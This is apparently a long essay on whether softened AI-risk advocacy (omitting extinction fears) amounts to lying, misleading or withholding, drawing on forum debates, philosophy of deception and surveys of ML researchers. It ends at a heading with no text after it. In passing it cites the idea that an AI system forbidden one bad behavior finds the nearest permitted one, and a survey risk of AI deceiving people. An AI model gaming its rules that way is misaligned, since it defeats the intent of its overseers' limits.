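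Another participant was alarmed, partly because the comment had originally mentioned a type of propaganda. They objected that if advocates choose arguments for being convincing, the same technique will work just as well for a false belief. The first participant removed the mention of propaganda and pointed out that he had never suggested saying anything untrue. As a test, he said he would be happy for someone who thought AI was *not* an existential risk to use the same technique on him, starting with points that made sense to him and giving him time to think about them. If everyone did that, he expected the most truthful arguments to win. The critic said this made them feel much more comfortable.

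A third participant thought that rules about truthfulness were too restrictive when there might be so little time left, and that advocates should use whatever arguments were most convincing. The participant who had defended the gentle approach rejected this.

Dana can apply his test to herself. Suppose an AI company's lobbyist invites the senator to a series of talks on medical AI, hoping he will decide for himself that regulation is a bad idea. Dana might not mind if the lobbyist told him what the company wanted. If the lobbyist kept it secret, she would probably think the senator had been tricked. So she should be open with the student about what she hopes the student will come to think.

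The participant's argument works best for *putting the mild topic first*, or for *staying silent* while a listener gets used to the subject. It is much weaker if the silence never ends. Nobody pushed Dana's student toward a conclusion, but he had no chance to judge the claim she considered most important. The argument also doesn't justify *replacing the topic*. If the student asks why AI safety matters and she talks only about stop signs, she is steering his judgment with an answer that isn't her own.

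Blunt speakers can also leave the conclusion to the listener. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* noticed that Soares's examples of good sentences mostly stated the speaker's own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it." His bad examples put pressure on the listener, such as one beginning "we can all agree." The commenter thought the blunter sentences left people freer to disagree. Dana could tell the senator what she believes and let him make up his mind.

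### Speakers who meant what they said

Some people sound mild because their views are mild. Tom, who gave Dana's talk from her notes, worries about car crashes and said so. A harder case is someone who takes extinction seriously but isn't sure enough to assert it as Soares does.

Yudkowsky's message was that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In a complaint, he contrasted this with a milder message common among effective altruists, that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of disaster is worryingly high. He seemed to think they chose the milder message largely because of what people can say in polite company. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that, in his view, the difference had more to do with how confident anyone can reasonably be about a poorly understood future technology.

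Muehlhauser had two answers about how bad things were. Since 2010, he had believed from his own reasoning that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered. When he also considered comparable cases and the opinions of others who had thought about the subject, he became more agnostic, and "probably" sometimes seemed too strong. If he gave an official only the more agnostic answer, he would be telling the truth as he saw it, but the official would learn more from hearing both. Muehlhauser published both, and said that people who believe the stronger claim should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly."

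Many people in the field would be exaggerating if they spoke like Yudkowsky. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. So at least half of them could not honestly say that everyone will probably die, although anyone who believes the chance is 25% would also be misleading people by calling it remote.

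Listeners can also mistake a lower estimate for a lack of concern. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, read a short review by the philosopher William MacAskill and took him to be fairly comfortable with how things were going. This reading shocked Shlegeris, who pointed out in a conversation Bensinger later posted that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important." As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the risk at perhaps 5%, thought a 5% risk was much too high, and considered the AI companies reckless. Bensinger thanked him for the correction.

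Critics should be careful about guessing what a mild-sounding speaker believes. Speakers can learn from the exchange too. If someone who works on AI risk full-time missed MacAskill's concern, a senator could easily miss it.

A sincere speaker hasn't softened anything, so sincerity doesn't excuse any of the five forms of softening. Some of the people critics accuse are sincere and therefore innocent, but someone who campaigns on a near-term concern they don't have is not.

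Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, later faced that accusation himself. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he complained that policy groups kept finding respectable projects that let them avoid telling lawmakers about extinction. He acknowledged that Control AI, whose current campaign he had devised, had once also campaigned on other issues, including deepfakes. A commenter called the deepfake campaign misleading and doubted that Control AI had thought deepfakes were so harmful. Alfour denied it was misleading and said the group had set out its arguments clearly. Readers who check those arguments still can't verify how worried the campaigners were.

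Another commenter on Alfour's post defended people who work on modest policies, such as more support for the UK government's AI safety institute or better tests of AI models. The commenter thought it was still unclear whether this achieved less than asking for an immediate moratorium on superintelligence, but opposed most campaigns about "current issues" because they often led to dishonest scaremongering. A researcher can ask a minister to fund better tests without pretending to be afraid of anything.

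### What Amodei told lawmakers

Dario Amodei has defended near-term framing to lawmakers. He told them that long-term risks are hard to approach from a policy perspective because they are abstract and distant, and suggested approaching them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them."

Amodei's statement was more open than Dana's talk, because the lawmakers learned that there were larger risks and that dealing with the smaller ones was partly practice. Bensinger objected to the words "long-term" and "distant". He thought nobody who expected powerful AI as soon as Amodei did could justify using them. If Amodei already expected it within a few years when he made the statement, Bensinger is right about the wording. Amodei could honestly recommend starting with imminent risks, but he would still have been understating how close the others were.

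The blogger Scott Alexander defended Amodei, arguing that Amodei had spoken plainly elsewhere. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly." He hadn't said that the situation was hopeless and only a pause could work, but Alexander thought this was because he didn't believe it.

Bensinger replied that he wasn't asking Amodei to say that. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average statement, giving more weight to the ones it tried hardest to get people to see. By that standard, a number Amodei gave on stage when asked doesn't count for much. Bensinger also thought nobody outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant.

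Even people inside the field may not know what Amodei's 25% refers to. Shlegeris believes that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. If so, most of the 25% must refer to something else, such as a permanent dictatorship. Amodei may have been sincere, but a listener who heard only the number could easily have thought he meant extinction.

### Being unsure what to ask for

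Some people are surer of the danger than of what to do about it. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* put the risk at about 25% but feared what a movement to stop AI might lead to. They felt they couldn't honestly call for a stop without being more specific about what they wanted from such a movement.

They were also uneasy about calling the risk unacceptable by the normal standards of risk management. They argued that no normal standard covers the future of humanity, and that using one would be as silly as the US or Britain citing such standards when debating whether to join the Second World War.

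This defends some people who seem to be engaged in *second-best advocacy*. If the commenter asks a senator for safety tests, they aren't hiding a preference for a halt, because they don't know whether a halt would help. Dana can't use this defence, because she does want a halt. The defence also doesn't justify saying nothing about the danger. A doctor who can't decide between two treatments still tells the patient about the disease, and the commenter could tell a senator that there is roughly a one-in-four chance of disaster and that they don't yet know which law to recommend.

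Some people give a fairly low estimate of the risk because they expect humanity to change course. Soares thought that they should still say plainly that humanity is currently heading for disaster. Otherwise an official might hear "10%" and decide that nobody needs to act, even though the figure was that low only because the speaker expected officials to act.

People can also reasonably disagree about how to talk to officials because they expect advanced AI at different times. After MIRI announced that it would speak more bluntly, one person argued that looking normal and slowly building connections suits some situations, but AI seems to need unusually fast and aggressive action by several countries. A critic of the blunt strategy replied that they expected advanced AI later than MIRI did, were less pessimistic, and had more faith in forceful government action. The critic thought bluntness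 made both very good and very bad results more likely, and considered that a poor gamble.

Muehlhauser defended patience on practical grounds. He credited most of the concrete progress on the worst risks from AI to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. He also thought the greatest barrier to further progress was a lack of political will. Muehlhauser funds AI policy work as part of his job, so he had a reason to think well of it, but he was also in a good position to see what it achieved.

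Working behind the scenes doesn't require softening the message, though. Someone who never gives an interview can still tell an official in private that AI might kill everyone. Muehlhauser's examples show that quiet work can get results, but they don't show whether the people who did it talked about extinction in their meetings.

### When adapting a message becomes a strategy

Speakers can adapt a message without leaving anything out by showing which claims are contentious, as Shlegeris advised. He recommended talking differently depending on whether listeners already agree with a claim, already disagree, have heard it and feel unsure, or have never thought about it. Some people in the last group will agree immediately, and others won't know what to think.

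If a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue. It is also harder for them to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask why the speaker believes it. So Dana might tell the senator that he probably agrees AI will be a huge deal but may well doubt that an AI system could try to take control, and that she would like to explain why she thinks it could. He would hear her full view and could easily argue with it. Adapting the message in this way involves none of the five forms of softening.

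Thane Ruthenis wanted to change much more. In *Reframing the AI Risk* (2022), he argued that people resisted the case for AI risk largely because it wasn't respectable. The media had turned AGI into science fiction, and researchers were embarrassed by the field's earlier failures to deliver what it promised.

He illustrated the power of wording with a well-known experiment about 600 people with a deadly disease. Participants chose between a treatment with a certain result and one that might save everyone or no one. When the researchers said the certain treatment would save 200 lives, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die, only 22% did, although the outcome was the same.

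Ruthenis wanted a new way of describing AI risk that would be accurate enough to survive scrutiny, improve the standing of people who supported it, and lead companies to act more safely. He proposed dropping words such as "intelligence" and "AGI" and treating AI as a kind of software. Large programs are often hard to understand and full of bugs and security holes. Most people would agree that it is madness to put a program in charge of critical infrastructure if nobody has checked it and nobody can fix it.

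He admitted that this didn't address the problem that worried him most, AI companies' experiments with large models inside their own labs. For that, he suggested borrowing language from nuclear power and pollution to talk about powerful "glitches" that could "spill over" into the outside world. Once this language had become respectable, advocates could move to a second stage and discuss AI systems that behave like agents. He hoped people would then accept these ideas as natural extensions of what they already believed.

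The advocate who talks to engineers also moves from familiar problems to strange ones, but he does it in a single conversation, and the engineers can object if they dislike where it is going. Under Ruthenis's plan, people would adopt and publicly support the software argument before advocates told them what they were being prepared for. Until the second stage, advocates would be *replacing the topic*. Their listeners would be wrong about why they were talking about software, even if everything they said about it was true.

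Even the software argument might not be accurate enough to meet his first condition. One commenter called it "dangerously misleading" to describe AI as software with bugs, because this implies that developers know what they want and only need to program more carefully. In fact, they produce AI systems through a training process they don't fully understand or control.

Another commenter predicted that researchers would see through the new vocabulary and conclude that "the paranoid AGI transhumanists are getting sneaky." The commenter also expected AGI to sound less like science fiction as AI improved, so advocates would gain less from avoiding the word. By January 2026, according to Alfour, the House of Lords was debating extinction risk from AI and a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

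## When selective emphasis counts as deception

Dana's critics object to what she left out, and nobody accuses her of saying anything false about stop signs. Part of the argument over whether she did wrong is about what words like "lying" and "deceiving" mean. Philosophers disagree on exact definitions, but their distinctions settle much of the dispute.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and deceiving

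*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which you lie when you tell another person something you believe is false and intend that person to believe it. Dana lies if she tells the senator that extinction is a remote possibility, because she thinks it more likely than not. She doesn't lie by leaving extinction out of her talk, because an omission isn't a statement. Silence can be a lie only if it stands in for a statement. For example, a California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury because he kept his hand down in response to questions, and the court took this as answering no.

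*Misleading* people means causing them to believe something false, whether or not you say anything false. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the sentence was true if the relationship was already over, but it suggested that there had never been one. People can mislead by accident, but many philosophers hold that *deceiving* someone requires intending them to form the false belief. Deception also has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone.

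*Withholding* information may leave people ignorant without making them wrong. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia, for example, isn't mistaken in the way that someone who thinks it's Riga is. If the student leaves Dana's talk with no view about what she fears most, she has withheld something from him. If he leaves believing that she mostly worries about road signs, she has misled him, and if she meant him to believe it, she has deceived him.

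Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used the word "deceive" much more broadly in a 1977 article. They counted letting someone acquire or keep a false belief as deception by omission. Suppose you know that your company forced out its chief executive for mismanagement, and you let a friend believe a news story that he resigned because of his health. In their sense, you have deceived your friend. They also counted letting someone go on without a true belief, so Dana would deceive the student even if he never wondered what she feared. Other philosophers object that leaving someone uninformed in this way isn't deceiving them. This definition would also make nearly everyone a deceiver, since nobody tells every listener everything they know.

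### Testing Leahy and Alfour's definition

Leahy and Alfour count it as lying when someone hides a belief and other people predictably end up with false ones, whatever the speaker intends. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement and an intention to deceive, and theirs requires neither. It is closer to Chisholm and Feehan's idea of deception, which can also be unintentional, but it is narrower in one respect, because the listener has to end up believing something false. It roughly describes *misleading by omission*, which means causing a false belief by leaving something out, without saying anything false.

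In the most popular reply to their post, a commenter preferred the word "misleading" and said that people don't generally call this a lie unless they add "by omission". The commenter also thought it wasn't obvious that omissions are as bad as lies, and was fairly sure most people don't think they are.

Alfour stood by the word "lie", explaining in *On lies and liars* that he uses it to mean "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Some writers on lying agree with him that a person can lie by withholding information but, unlike him, they require an intent to deceive.

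One of Alfour's critics pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as nothing but the truth, and argued that the oath wouldn't need the extra words if omissions were already lies. Alfour called this the worst feedback of its kind he had received. The critic's argument is a decent one about what "lie" means but a poor defense of leaving things out, because the extra words are presumably there to stop witnesses from misleading a jury without saying anything false.

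In *Lying by Omission*, Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) tested how ordinary Americans use the word "lie". Participants read about Bob and Mary, who co-own a painting supply shop. Mary has asked Bob to tell her when the lime-green paint is getting low. He doesn't want to buy any more, so when it runs short he says nothing. When asked only whether Bob had lied, 58% of participants said yes, compared with 92% for a version in which Bob told Mary they had plenty.

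The researchers suspected that some people had answered yes because they disapproved of Bob and had no other way to say so. They asked a new group to tick all the descriptions that applied from a list. Only 6% ticked "lied" for the silent Bob, while 96% ticked "withheld information". In a larger experiment with six different stories, 15% called the omission a lie.

Leahy and Alfour were especially concerned about lies on "grave matters", but higher stakes made little difference here. When the paint had tested positive for toxins, 25% said that Bob lied by keeping quiet, compared with 14% when it was only running low, and the difference could have been due to chance. People who didn't call Bob's silence a lie may still have thought that he behaved terribly.

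Only about a quarter of the group with the longer list said that Bob had *misled* Mary by staying silent. But Dana talked for forty minutes about the subject her department had asked about, which is more like Bob giving Mary a long inventory of the paint and leaving out the green. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis argues that half-truths like this can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

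Another difficulty with Alfour's definition is that it's unclear who must be able to predict the false belief. As a commenter on his follow-up pointed out, it can't be the speaker, because Alfour says people can lie by accident. It can't be the listeners either, since they would then discount what they heard. The commenter considered a standard based on what the speaker's peers would generally know, but found it rather subjective. That standard is probably still the best reading available, and it is easy to apply to Dana's case, because most people who give talks could guess what a student would conclude from hers.

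### Whether misleading is better than lying

If Dana misled the student without lying to him, that might still be less bad than lying. In a 1997 article, the philosopher Jonathan Adler defended a view of this kind, based on Kant. On this view, a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, but someone who misleads is only partly responsible, because the listener drew the conclusion.

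Jennifer Saul rejected this in a 2012 book. In her reply, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, she imagines two mugging victims, one who was careful to stay in safe areas and one who wandered through dangerous areas with a bulging wallet in view. The second victim did more to bring the mugging about, but the second mugger is no less guilty. Saul concludes in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, outside some very special contexts, people who feel they need to deceive someone might as well lie. She suggests that misleading seems better than lying because we confuse our judgment of the act with our judgment of the person.

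The reviewer wasn't quite convinced, because a misled listener has to form a belief, while a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything. That difference is real, but it wouldn't do much to excuse Dana if she chose her topic because she knew which belief the student would form.

Dana could also point out that she never *said* AI safety was about road signs. Barber (2019) answers this defense in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* by comparing two shoplifters. One disables the security tags. The other drops things carelessly into his bag and, if anyone stops him, claims it was an innocent mistake. The second shoplifter is harder to catch because he has an excuse, but he is no less guilty.

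Barber thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to whether someone says a falsehood or only suggests it. In Barber's view, it matters more whether they *express* it, through either a statement or a hint. To express a claim, you have to intend the listener to recognize that you are making it. Barber calls it dishonest to express something you know is untrue.

In an example of Adler's, Larry asks Mark where Laura is, not knowing that Mark and Laura have just separated. Mark replies that she's away on business, which is true. Adler thought a tactful hint like this was better than a lie. Barber thinks whether Mark was honest depends on what he took Larry to be asking. If he heard an anxious question about whether everything was all right, his answer implied that it was, and he was dishonest. If he heard a simple question about where Laura was, he answered honestly, even if he was glad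 to let Larry assume the best.

What Dana's talk implies depends on what her department asked for. If it had asked her why AI safety matters, spending forty minutes on stop signs would imply that stop signs are the reason. If it had asked her to present her research on robustness, the talk would imply nothing about her worst fear. It asked for a talk on AI safety, which falls between the two, and her critics and defenders may disagree partly because they imagine different requests.

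Philosophers who disagree about lying and misleading can still agree that withholding is different. Kant thought lying was never permissible, but he distinguished it from reticence, a distinction Mahon (2011) examines in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*. In *The morality of deception*, Lycan agrees with Saul that lying is no worse than deceiving by implication. But he also argues that the supposed scale from lying down to nondisclosure has a large break in it, with deceiving on one side and merely withholding information on the other.

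The forum post *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* argues that a rule against false statements doesn't achieve much by itself. It borrows an idea from AI alignment, that if you forbid an AI system one bad behavior, it may find the nearest one you still allow. Likewise, people who may not say false things can pick true things that serve the same purpose. But it also says that everyone does this whenever they speak, for instance by mentioning successes more often than embarrassments. If so, choosing what to emphasize can't be wrong in itself, and we need some way to tell when it misleads.

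### When silence misleads

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a speaker fears extinction. The listener assumes that 30% of speakers with this fear would leave extinction out of a talk, compared with 95% of speakers without it. The speaker never mentions extinction. How likely should the listener now think it is that the speaker fears it?

Suppose there are 1,000 speakers like this one. Of the 200 who fear extinction, 60 leave it out. Of the 800 who don't, 760 leave it out. Only 60 of the 820 silent speakers fear extinction, so a listener who hears no mention of it should lower the estimated chance that the speaker fears it from 20% to about 7%. If the speaker is Dana, who does fear extinction, her silence has made the listener's estimate less accurate.

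Suppose instead that the talk is a ten-minute conference presentation about one experiment, and the listener expects 95% of speakers to leave extinction out, whether or not they fear it. Then 190 of the 950 silent speakers fear it, which is still 20%, so the listener learns nothing from a speaker's silence about whether they fear extinction. Dana behaves the same way in both cases, but she misleads people only if they expected a speaker with her fear to mention it.

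| Share of worried speakers who leave extinction out | Silent speakers who fear it | Silent speakers who don't | Chance that a silent speaker fears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 760 | about 7% |
| 80% | 160 | 760 | about 17% |
| 95% | 190 | 760 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the middle row shows how softened messaging could mislead people about a whole field even if no speaker lies. If listeners expect 30% of worried speakers to keep quiet and 80% actually do, they will put the chance at 7% when it should be 17%.

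Some evidence suggests that people are too trusting of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which one player could share private information with another or withhold it. The senders shared good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they heard nothing. People who attend a talk on AI rarely get such feedback, because they rarely find out later what the speaker left out. The senders, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would act, and what they withheld was closely related to their predictions. A laboratory game is very different from a lecture, but the result makes it harder for Dana to say that she had no idea what the student would think.

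Telling people about the practice makes silence less misleading. Anyone who read Hendrycks's 2022 post explaining what the 2021 paper had left out will draw weaker conclusions from the next paper that doesn't mention extinction. But this disadvantages Tom, who rarely thinks about extinction. His silence used to be good evidence that he didn't fear it. Once listeners know that worried speakers often keep quiet, they can't tell his silence from Dana's.

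The same reasoning answers an objection to Alfour's definition. A commenter invited him to reveal his five most controversial political opinions, on the grounds that withholding them would be lying by his own account. Another asked whether a president who won't disclose details of new military hardware is a liar. But most people keep controversial opinions to themselves at work, whatever those opinions are, so their colleagues learn nothing from the silence, and everyone expects presidents to keep military secrets. Neither silence predictably causes a false belief, so neither is a lie even by Alfour's definition. Alfour also wrote that it should be acceptable to lie to people who pry into your private life.

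Confidential information is a harder case. The second commenter had signed contracts not to share certain facts, and those facts had shaped their opinions on other subjects. When asked for one of those opinions, the commenter could give it and risk revealing the secret, or give the opinion they would have held without knowing the secret. Employees of AI companies could easily face this choice. They can at least say that they aren't free to explain everything they think, so that listeners don't read much into what they leave out.

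### Asking for less than you want

The wage campaigner in the popular reply wants $20 an hour but asks for $15. The campaigner would become dishonest by telling a reporter that $15 is all anyone could reasonably want. The commenter applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that someone can think a perfect society would pause AI development and still think it makes more sense to advocate responsible scaling policies in our society.

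Second-best advocates have a partial defense when they are bargaining, because people don't expect an opening request to be a complete account of what someone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger claim by the philosopher Thomas Carson. He imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their highest or lowest price, each knowing that the other does too. On his definition, neither is lying, because neither is guaranteeing that what they say is true.

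If the senator sees Dana as a lobbyist bargaining with him, he will probably assume that she wants more than she asks for. If he sees her as a scientist telling him what the situation requires, he will take her request for mandatory safety tests as her honest estimate of what would be enough. She may prefer him to see her as a scientist, since that makes her more persuasive, but then she can't also claim a negotiator's freedom to ask for less than she wants.

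The wage campaigner also hides less than Dana does. Someone who asks for $15 has already revealed the complaint that people earn too little, and the senator only has to guess how far the campaigner would go. If Dana asks for safety tests, the senator doesn't know how much she wants or what she fears, though she could tell him both in one more sentence.

### Five versions of one talk

Suppose Dana gives her robustness talk on five occasions, to audiences of researchers and officials, and changes only how she treats extinction.

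On one occasion she tells the audience that robustness is her main worry about AI. Tom could say the same sentence honestly, but from her it is a lie on every definition here, because she believes it is false and wants people to believe it. Both sides should condemn the lie, since defenders of softened messaging usually say that it involves no false statements.

On another occasion, someone asks Dana whether AI could kill everyone, and she laughs and calls for the next question. A laugh arguably isn't a statement, so the traditional definition may not count it as a lie. But she intends the audience to understand that she finds the idea silly, which makes her dishonest by Barber's test. Both sides should condemn this as well, because it misleads people about her view and makes the questioner look foolish for raising a fear that Dana shares. She could have said that she takes the question seriously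 but has no time for it today. She could even have declined to answer, which would have left people unsure of her view without misleading them.

If a speaker talks about stop signs for thirty-five minutes, then spends five saying that she expects AI to kill everyone and explaining how robustness relates to that, both sides should accept the talk as honest. A critic might object to the order, but anyone who stays to the end knows what she believes. This defense would fail if she reduced the ending to a phrase about "long-term risks", or if she knew that half the room had to leave early.

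Both sides should also accept a talk in which she asks for mandatory safety tests and adds that she would prefer a worldwide halt. The commenter with the wage example did not object to advocating a second-best policy, and Leahy and Alfour asked people to say so if they want AGI progress to stop. But the audience still might not know why she wants a halt. She could pass Leahy and Alfour's test and fail Soares's, which requires her to name the danger, so she would do better to mention extinction too.

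The two sides still disagree about the original talk, where she never raises extinction and nobody asks, though not in every setting. In a conference session on computer vision, few listeners would expect to hear about her worst fear, and they would infer nothing from its absence. But if the organizers advertised the talk as "Why AI safety matters", she would be giving a false answer to the question in the title, and her defenders should admit it.

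If the talk is about AI safety in general, critics will say that the student's mistake was predictable. Defenders will say that he drew his own conclusion from true facts, and that audiences don't expect speakers to list every worry. Who is right depends on what listeners expect from such a talk, which the invented percentages above don't show. Dana could ask herself whether the student would be surprised to learn what she thinks. If he would be, she probably knew that her talk would mislead him.

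### What scientists and advisers owe their listeners

The two sides could agree about all five talks and still disagree about what Dana should do. Leahy and Alfour want people to adopt a norm of publicly stating their true beliefs about grave matters. Alfour argues that it is hard to admit how dangerous the race to superintelligence is while nobody knows what everyone else thinks. That argument would apply even if Dana's silence misled nobody, so it supports a duty to inform people, which is more demanding than a duty not to deceive them. Calling omissions "lies" makes it easy to confuse the two duties. A defender can accept the duty not to deceive and deny that everyone who fears extinction must say so publicly.

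It is harder to deny that some people's roles give them a duty to inform. In another experiment by Chernak and colleagues, Bob explicitly either agreed or refused to be responsible for telling Mary about the paint. When he had agreed, 85% of participants called his later silence a lie, compared with 41% when he had refused. The researchers suggested two explanations, which could both be true. Once Bob had agreed, his silence may have communicated to Mary that there was enough paint, or he may have lied when he agreed, because he didn't mean it.

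Someone who agrees to advise the senator on AI risk is in much the same position as Bob after he agreed. The senator will expect advisers to mention their gravest concern. If he thinks only 10% of advisers who feared extinction would leave it out, an adviser's silence should lower his estimate that the adviser fears extinction from 20% to about 3%. The role therefore makes silence more misleading, and it also gives the adviser a stronger duty to speak.

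The law treats some omissions as deception. According to *Omissions Can Amount To Fraud*, one party to a deal can have a duty to disclose more if it has made "a partial or ambiguous statement" that would otherwise mislead the other. Dana isn't selling the senator anything, but her list of AI's dangers is a partial statement if it omits the one she thinks most likely to kill him. In Britain, one of the official principles of public life is that holders of public office should be truthful. Barber reads this as covering what they express as well as what they literally say.

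Courts don't always require so much. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness truthfully replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer wasn't perjury, and that the lawyer should have spotted the evasion. Barber finds it peculiar to excuse the witness just because the lawyer also had a job to do.

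Adler suggested that lawyers could close this gap by asking, "To the best of your knowledge, are there any other relevant facts?" The senator could ask Dana whether anything about AI worries her more than what she has told him. She would then have to tell him, refuse to answer, or lie. But he may never think to ask, and an adviser who counts on that treats him like an opponent in court.

Scientists also have a sometimes conflicting duty to claim no more than their evidence supports. Dana's belief that AI will probably kill everyone isn't a result of her experiments on snowy signs, so she has good reason to leave it out of a paper about them, and readers of technical papers don't expect to find it there. She could also reasonably worry that her unrelated success with road signs would lead people to give her forecast extra weight. On one philosopher's view, people who assert a claim without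 qualification while undecided about it are lying too, so a colleague who only suspects that AI could cause extinction shouldn't state it as fact.

This duty limits how Dana states her fear more than whether she may mention it. The senator who asks her what to prepare for and the student who asks her to help him choose a thesis want her judgment as well as her results. The student is about to spend several years on a problem partly because of her. She can tell him that her belief in the larger danger is an opinion, that many of her colleagues disagree, and that he should read the arguments before he decides.

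## How audiences respond to softened and candid messages

Some tests of messages about AI risk measure whether an audience likes a message, and others measure whether it changes what people believe. Fewer measure whether people act on it or still trust the speaker later. A message that does well on one measure may not do well on another. The student who heard about stop signs might enjoy the talk, believe all of it, and go back to the thesis he was already writing. Whether the talk worked depends on what Dana wanted from him. The researchers interviewed in early 2022 were much more likely to report a lasting change in their beliefs than a change in their work.

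### Machine learning researchers

Defenders of softened messaging can point to a small study of what researchers like to read. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns recruited about 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences. All of them went through the same eight pieces in the same order, and scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three scores gave roughly this ranking:

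1. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow
2. Gates's own talk on what researchers think about AI risk, about level with Sam Bowman's essay asking language researchers to engage with AI safety
3. John Schulman's discussion of common arguments about alignment, about level with an essay by Stuart Russell called "Of Myths and Moonshine"
4. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
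5. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard
6. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power

The pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith were probably the most direct about existential risk, and they ranked last. In written comments, researchers often complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fears. They wanted to hear experimental evidence from AI researchers.

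The order near the top is uncertain. Steinhardt's posts had a mean liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk had 5.4. A reader calculated that if researchers liked the two equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 29% of the time. That calculation treated the scores as coming from different people, but the same people rated both, so a paired comparison could give a different figure.

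A more serious objection is that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe. Another pointed out that an article with nothing to do with AI risk could have won. Gates and Burns hadn't asked how far each piece changed people's minds, and several readers wanted to know.

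Gates's talk also suggests that researchers don't only like softened messages. It spends 48 minutes on alignment and existential risk, and the researchers liked it about as much as anything else they saw. They may have liked it because Gates reports what other researchers think, much as Hobbhahn preferred to explain why some people worry. They may also have rated it more favorably because Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, though they seemed willing to criticize the talk.

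The eight pieces differed in author, style and subject as well as in candor. The researchers could see who had written each one, and one reader suggested swapping the names to find out how much prestige mattered. A fairer test of softening would compare two versions of one author's text, with and without the warning about extinction. The scores date from 2022, before GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

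Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading changes experts' beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. One was from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", one was a vivid account of AI in the near future, and one was an older warning that dealt mainly with other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

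Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible. One complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Field's survey can't establish whether candid and mild messages work equally well on experts. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage if the software divided them evenly. With groups that small, Field could have detected only a large difference.

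The answers people gave before reading are more informative. A little over three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An audience like this might accept that Dana is raising a subject scientists should discuss and still think her estimate is far too high.

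Many of the experts hadn't studied the arguments. Only 21% said they had good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. People who knew less about such ideas tended to worry less, and Field suspects that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, a talk on stop signs would not reduce it. But the correlation was weak, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

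A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has since asked 272 AI experts from many countries how likely an AI catastrophe is. The survey took place in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

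Saeri and colleagues didn't test any messages, and their panel included some AI safety researchers. Still, their results suggest that someone who warns experts about catastrophe is no longer an obvious outsider. The results don't imply that the panel expects extinction, because a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. If Dana told the senator that experts see a 20% chance of AI catastrophe and let him think she meant extinction, she would be misleading him even though her statement was true.

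### The public

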